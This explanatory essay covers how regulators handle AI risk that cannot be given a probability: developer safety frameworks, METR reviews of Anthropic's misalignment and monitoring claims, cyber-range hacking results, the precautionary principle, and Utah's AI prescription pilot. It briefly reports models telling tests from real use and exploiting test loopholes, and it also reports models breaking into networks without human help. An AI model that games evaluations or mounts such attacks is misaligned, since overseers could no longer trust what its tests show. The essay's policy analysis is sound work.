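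Similar models can face different requirements under different frameworks. Anterola and colleagues compare two releases from April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed it as "High" risk under its framework and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten, but no threshold in Anthropic's framework applied, because Anthropic had removed cyberattacks as a category two months earlier. Anthropic could still take precautions, but its framework didn't commit it to any.

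### An outside review of a low-risk finding

Some developers also publish reports on the risk from their current models. In May 2026, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR had access to unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

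A second review dealt with misalignment, where a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (October 2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also thought, based on examples withheld from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

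Anthropic and its reviewer, METR, agreed on the risk level but for different reasons, which the level alone does not show. In fault-tree terms, Anthropic presented several barriers between a misaligned model and a catastrophe, while METR relied mainly on one. That barrier weakens as models become more capable, whereas good monitoring could still work for the next model.

### How fast an input goes out of date

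Hacking tests show how quickly AI capabilities can change. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed an average of 16 steps.

Eight months later, the UK AI Security Institute (December 2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had broken into a much harder network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and both models did original security research to break in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

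The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had already noted that its networks lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alarms. An assessor therefore can't use the success rate as P for a real company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by another evaluator, Irregular, reports that the average success rate on simulated attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra, but that neither model solved any of the hardest challenges on real software and hardware.

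Forecasts have gone out of date almost as fast as test results. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks would become 2.8 times longer at the first rate and 5.9 times longer at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though this could be a one-time jump, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

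The ransomware estimate has also become dated. When Murray and colleagues ran their simulations in October 2025, the best Cybench score they used was 55%, and a system that solved all the tasks was hypothetical. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the top score at about 93% and rejected Cybench as an indicator because it could hardly distinguish between new models. BountyBench was still far from solved, so only part of the hypothetical case had come true.

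The estimate of 200 attempts per gang may be out of date too. It was based on how much work ten people can do, at roughly five working days per attempt. At the $30,000 salary the researchers assumed, five days of work cost about $580, more than three times what GPT-6.2 Astra cost to run on the institute's network. If AI agents could do this work against real companies, staff time would no longer limit the number of attempts, and N could rise even if P stayed the same.

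Under the Code of Practice, developers should update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A report from April 2026 would have needed only one scheduled update before the December results. Developers could make outdated estimates easier to spot by stating what each one assumes about model capabilities, such as "no model can break into a hardened network unaided". Readers of the institute's December report would then know which estimates to redo.

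## Regulating when probabilities cannot be estimated

Murray and colleagues estimated yearly ransomware losses, but the top of their range was about 200 times the bottom. Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. Regulators still have to decide whether companies may release AI systems that could add to these risks, and on what conditions. Some methods for making that decision require only an idea of what could go wrong, and a few don't require even that.

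### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk from uncertainty. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, he thought that science could measure risk objectively, but that people could only estimate uncertainty subjectively. *Risky Advice*, a newspaper column in The New Dawn, gives established consumer products and routine transport safety as examples of risk in Knight's sense. A talking toy is still too new to be one of those established products.

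Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, extended the distinction to four conditions. According to *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing*, the conditions differ in how much people know about the possible outcomes and the likelihood of each.

| Condition | Outcomes | Probabilities | AI example | Suitable tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | Scan-reading software misses tumours at a rate that trials have measured | Ordinary risk assessment |
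| Uncertainty | Known | Unknown | A language model helps someone build a biological weapon | Worst-case scenarios and limits on access |
| Ambiguity | Disputed | Known | Recruitment software shortlists 10% of older applicants and 20% of younger ones, and people disagree about how grave that is | Deliberation with the people affected |
| Ignorance | Unknown | Unknown | Children talk to AI companions every day from the age of three | Monitoring, and decisions that are easy to reverse |

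Under ambiguity, more data doesn't settle the question. The town council could know both shortlisting rates exactly and still have to decide whether unequal treatment is a grave harm when it corrects the mistake within two weeks. Under ignorance, an authority can't even write a worst-case scenario for the harm that matters. A single product can involve several of these conditions. For the talking toy, a burn from a match is a case of uncertainty, while the toy's effect on how children learn to make friends is closer to ignorance.

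Many statisticians doubt that a separate category of uncertainty is necessary. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* reports the Bayesian view that subjective probability is the only coherent way to compare options with uncertain outcomes, and that it can in principle also represent gaps in knowledge. Other probability theorists reply that there may be no firm basis for confidence in any particular value. The Bayesians are right that someone who approves a product has implicitly treated its danger as small enough. But the Safety Gate table gives the same risk level for a probability of 1 in 10,000 whether the assessor measured it or guessed it, so the authority needs to know how the assessor arrived at the figure.

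The EU's food safety authority, EFSA, distinguishes two reasons why assessors may be unable to give a number. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that an uncertainty is literally unquantifiable if nobody can define the question well. "Will AI companions spoil childhood?" is too vague to quantify. Assessors may also lack the evidence to answer a clear question at the time. For example, they cannot yet say how many children who use a talking toy daily will need speech therapy by the age of seven, but a long enough study could answer that.

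### The precautionary principle in EU law

The EU's treaties make the precautionary principle a basis of environmental policy, and EU courts also apply it to health and consumer safety. The General Product Safety Regulation requires authorities to take due account of the principle. EU food law, which has the clearest wording, allows provisional measures if an assessment of the available information identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty persists.

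Under the precautionary principle, authorities can act before harm is proven, but not on a purely hypothetical risk based on conjecture. The court now called the General Court held this in *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), when it upheld the Council's ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The Council feared that bacteria would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to humans, although a scientific committee had found the evidence insufficient.

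*The Idea of Precaution*, a paper on the ethics of biotechnology, examines a more demanding thesis, that people have a duty to prevent or limit possible damage even if they know only that its probability is above zero. An authority that followed this thesis literally would have to act on every talking toy, since some harm is always possible. EU law avoids this by requiring a prior assessment.

Once the evidence is sufficient, the authority has to choose a measure. The Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle calls for measures proportionate to the chosen level of protection and consistent with those for similar products. The authority should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and review the measure as new data arrive. It may also make the producer responsible for supplying the missing evidence.

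Suppose a small study links conversational toys to delayed speech in children under four. An authority could restrict the toys to older children, require manufacturers to pay for a larger study, and review the restriction after two years. A ban for all ages would be harder to defend, because the age limit already addresses the suspected harm.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle can forbid every option, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which also kills people. Likewise, if an authority refuses to approve scan-reading software because nobody can estimate how often it will mislead radiologists, some patients will die of tumours the software would have found. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they pay attention to new and vivid dangers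 and overlook familiar ones.

One reply is that EU law doesn't contain the strict principle, since the authority must also consider the consequences of inaction. This avoids paralysis, but to compare the deaths the software might cause with those it might prevent, the authority still needs the probabilities it doesn't have.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) instead restricts the principle to cases that meet three conditions borrowed from John Rawls: decision-makers have little reliable information about probabilities, some options have unacceptable outcomes, and they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that a cautious option guarantees. Gardiner argues that in such cases it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Sunstein accepts a similar principle for catastrophes.

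The scan-reading software does not meet these conditions, because patients care a great deal about earlier treatment and may die under either option. A three-month delay for a chatbot that might help a novice build a biological weapon comes closer to meeting them, provided the delay mainly inconveniences users. The case for delay is weaker if the same model might also speed up work on a vaccine.

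Supporters of precaution also point out that an authority can lift a restriction later but can't undo a catastrophe. This is a good argument for temporary delays, though a delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as the death of a patient who needed the product. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats precaution as a general rule for approving products, but precaution can still guide decisions where one option's worst possible outcome is far worse than the others'.

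### Acting early or waiting

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Sometimes an authority can make the choice without a precise probability. Suppose a safeguard for companion chatbots costs €10 million a year and would prevent all of their harm. That harm is either negligible or €100 million a year, and a study will show which in two years. If the harm is real, acting now prevents €200 million of harm for €20 million, a net gain of €180 million over waiting. If it isn't, acting now wastes €20 million. With q as the probability that the harm is real, acting early is better when:

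q × 180 > (1 − q) × 20, or q > 10%

The authority only has to judge whether q is above or below 10%, which is easier than estimating it. A duty to review helps keep this threshold low. If nobody repeals an unnecessary safeguard for ten years, the waste rises to €100 million and the threshold to 36%. An authority that reliably withdraws rules that turn out to be unnecessary can therefore justify acting on weaker evidence.

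Waiting for better evidence before regulating helps only if that evidence will arrive. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A test that finds no problem may reflect only how a model behaves when it detects a test. In 2025, several companies acted without conclusive evidence, releasing new models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

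### Tools that need no probability

Authorities have five main tools that they can use before anyone has estimated a probability.

| Tool | Example | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed design requirement | An AI agent can't send a rejection letter until a person approves it | Known dangers, however rare | Dangers that nobody thought of when writing the rule |
| Worst-case limit | A purchasing agent can't spend more than €10,000 a day | Very large losses from one system | Small harms below the limit, which can add up |
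| Staged release | A provider admits 100 users, then 1,000, then everyone | Frequent failures that show quickly | Rare failures and slow harms |
| Incident reporting | A provider tells the authority about serious accidents | The same failure recurring in many places | Harm that nobody notices or connects with the system |
| Recall | An authority orders a provider to withdraw a faulty version | Further harm once someone has found the fault | Harm already done, and copies that the provider can't reach |

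Design requirements and worst-case limits take effect before anyone suffers harm, so they suit irreversible harm best. But an authority has to set a limit at the right level. If 1,000 companies use purchasing agents built on the same model, a shared fault could cost them a total of €10 million in a day without any agent exceeding its €10,000 limit.

Staged release relies on harm appearing before the next stage begins. If a chatbot's effect on mental health takes two years to show and each stage lasts three months, everyone will be using the chatbot before the first users fall ill. Staged release also reveals little about deliberate misuse. A first group of vetted users will probably contain nobody who wants to build a weapon, so their experience can't show what such a person would do with the model.

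Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it finds a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A reasonable likelihood is a low threshold, which helps authorities learn of problems early. However, when a teenager's mood declines over a year of conversations, the provider has no single incident to report.

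Authorities can order the recall of a high-risk system that proves dangerous, even if it meets all the Act's requirements. A provider can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but if it has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone with a copy can keep using it. Recall can also create danger. A hospital that has let its second readers go may be unable to check scans safely when the software is withdrawn, so it needs a fallback before it starts to rely on the system.

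### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah is combining these tools in a one-year pilot that runs until 5 October 2027. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of an adult's face and answers to a questionnaire, then issues a first prescription for acne. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and can't order oral drugs such as isotretinoin. "Hard stops" block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. The office is less willing to test clinical uses where a wrong answer would do more harm or the harm would be harder to undo.

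Physicians check fewer prescriptions as the pilot progresses. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's schedule:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
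3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule, with only one physician in the first stage but more frequent reviews afterwards (daily in the second stage and weekly in the third). The state's page matches the company's account. The number of cases reviewed matters more for the statistics than how often they are reviewed.

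The table shows the chance that at least one dangerous prescription occurs among the patients whose cases physicians review in full. The figures are based on one prescription per patient, and the 500 patients include the first 100.

| True rate of dangerous prescriptions | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
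| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

If the physicians find no dangerous prescriptions, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the rate of such prescriptions at 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. That is probably good enough for skin creams, whose usual side effect is irritation. The same stages would be almost useless for the dosing software that kills one patient in 20,000, because the chance of a death among the first 500 patients is only 2.5%. The pilot's safety therefore depends more on the short list of drugs than on the number of reviews.

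The hard stops are tested less thoroughly than these figures suggest, because only patients who should be stopped provide any evidence.

If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the app catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients. If it catches all 25 such patients among the first 500, that upper limit falls to about 11%. Deliberate tests can lower the limit much faster, and the Utah Office of AI Policy says independent firms will stress-test the safeguards.

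To reach the next stage, the AI needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that, according to the company, clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations. But 100 cases are too few to distinguish a good system from a slightly worse one. If physicians would agree with an AI 93% of the time in the long run, it has a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases. The agreement rate also counts a harmless preference for another cream the same as a dangerous mistake.

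In the third stage, most prescriptions go unreviewed. Suppose the app issues 1,000 a month for nine months and one in 1,000 is dangerous. About nine patients then receive a dangerous prescription, and the 10% sample has a 59% chance of including at least one of them. Reviewing every reported side effect will catch many of the others. It won't catch an early skin cancer that the app has mistaken for acne, because the cream may cause no side effect while the cancer grows.

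If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The state can also end the agreement at any time. The contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company from disclaiming liability for physical or medical harm, so the company has a financial reason to look for failures that the sample misses.

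Utah has already had to correct the stages of an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. Doctronic could originally move to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 for each group of drugs. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 results without a failure would have bounded each group's failure rate at about 11%. With 250 results without a failure in each group, the bound is 1.2%.

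### Fixed requirements in nuclear power and aviation

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of the wider risks. A deterministic requirement applies no matter how unlikely the event is.

Under US rules, for example, the designers of a conventional nuclear reactor must assume that its largest cooling pipe breaks. They have to show that emergency cooling would keep the metal around the fuel below 1,204°C, even if one safety component failed at the same time. They can't avoid the requirement by arguing that such pipes almost never break.

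Nuclear analysts also estimate the probabilities of many different accidents. The first major study, in 1975, found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that the fixed requirements were mainly designed for. Four years later, a stuck valve and operators who misread the situation led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had drawn attention to this kind of accident, which the requirements did not adequately address. But the requirements still protect the public if an analyst's probabilities are wrong.

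In addition to their one-in-a-billion limit, aviation regulators require that no single failure cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability. This requirement works only if someone rates the severity of each failure correctly. On the Boeing 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could make the flight control software push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had rated this failure as less than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would correct it in time. The failure contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

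Touzet and colleagues argue that AI needs both kinds of requirement, but that today's opaque models make deterministic guarantees hard to give. Engineers design a reactor's cooling system part by part and can calculate how it will behave. A neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so its developers have no comparable design to calculate from. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe.

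The argument is strongest for requirements on what a model itself will do, but engineers can often place the requirement outside the model. In Utah, a few lines of ordinary code could check each prescription against the approved list and block isotretinoin, whatever the network recommended. A hospital can apply aviation's single-failure rule by requiring a second reader, so that one wrong output can't clear a scan.

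A fixed requirement works when the permitted outputs can be listed. A talking toy can explain how to light a match in countless ways, and a filter meant to catch them all is usually another neural network with its own failure rate. Better methods of proof wouldn't be enough, because someone would first have to define precisely which sentences endanger a child. A manufacturer could meet the requirement by limiting the toy to sentences that people had checked, but the toy could then no longer hold the open conversations that parents are paying for.
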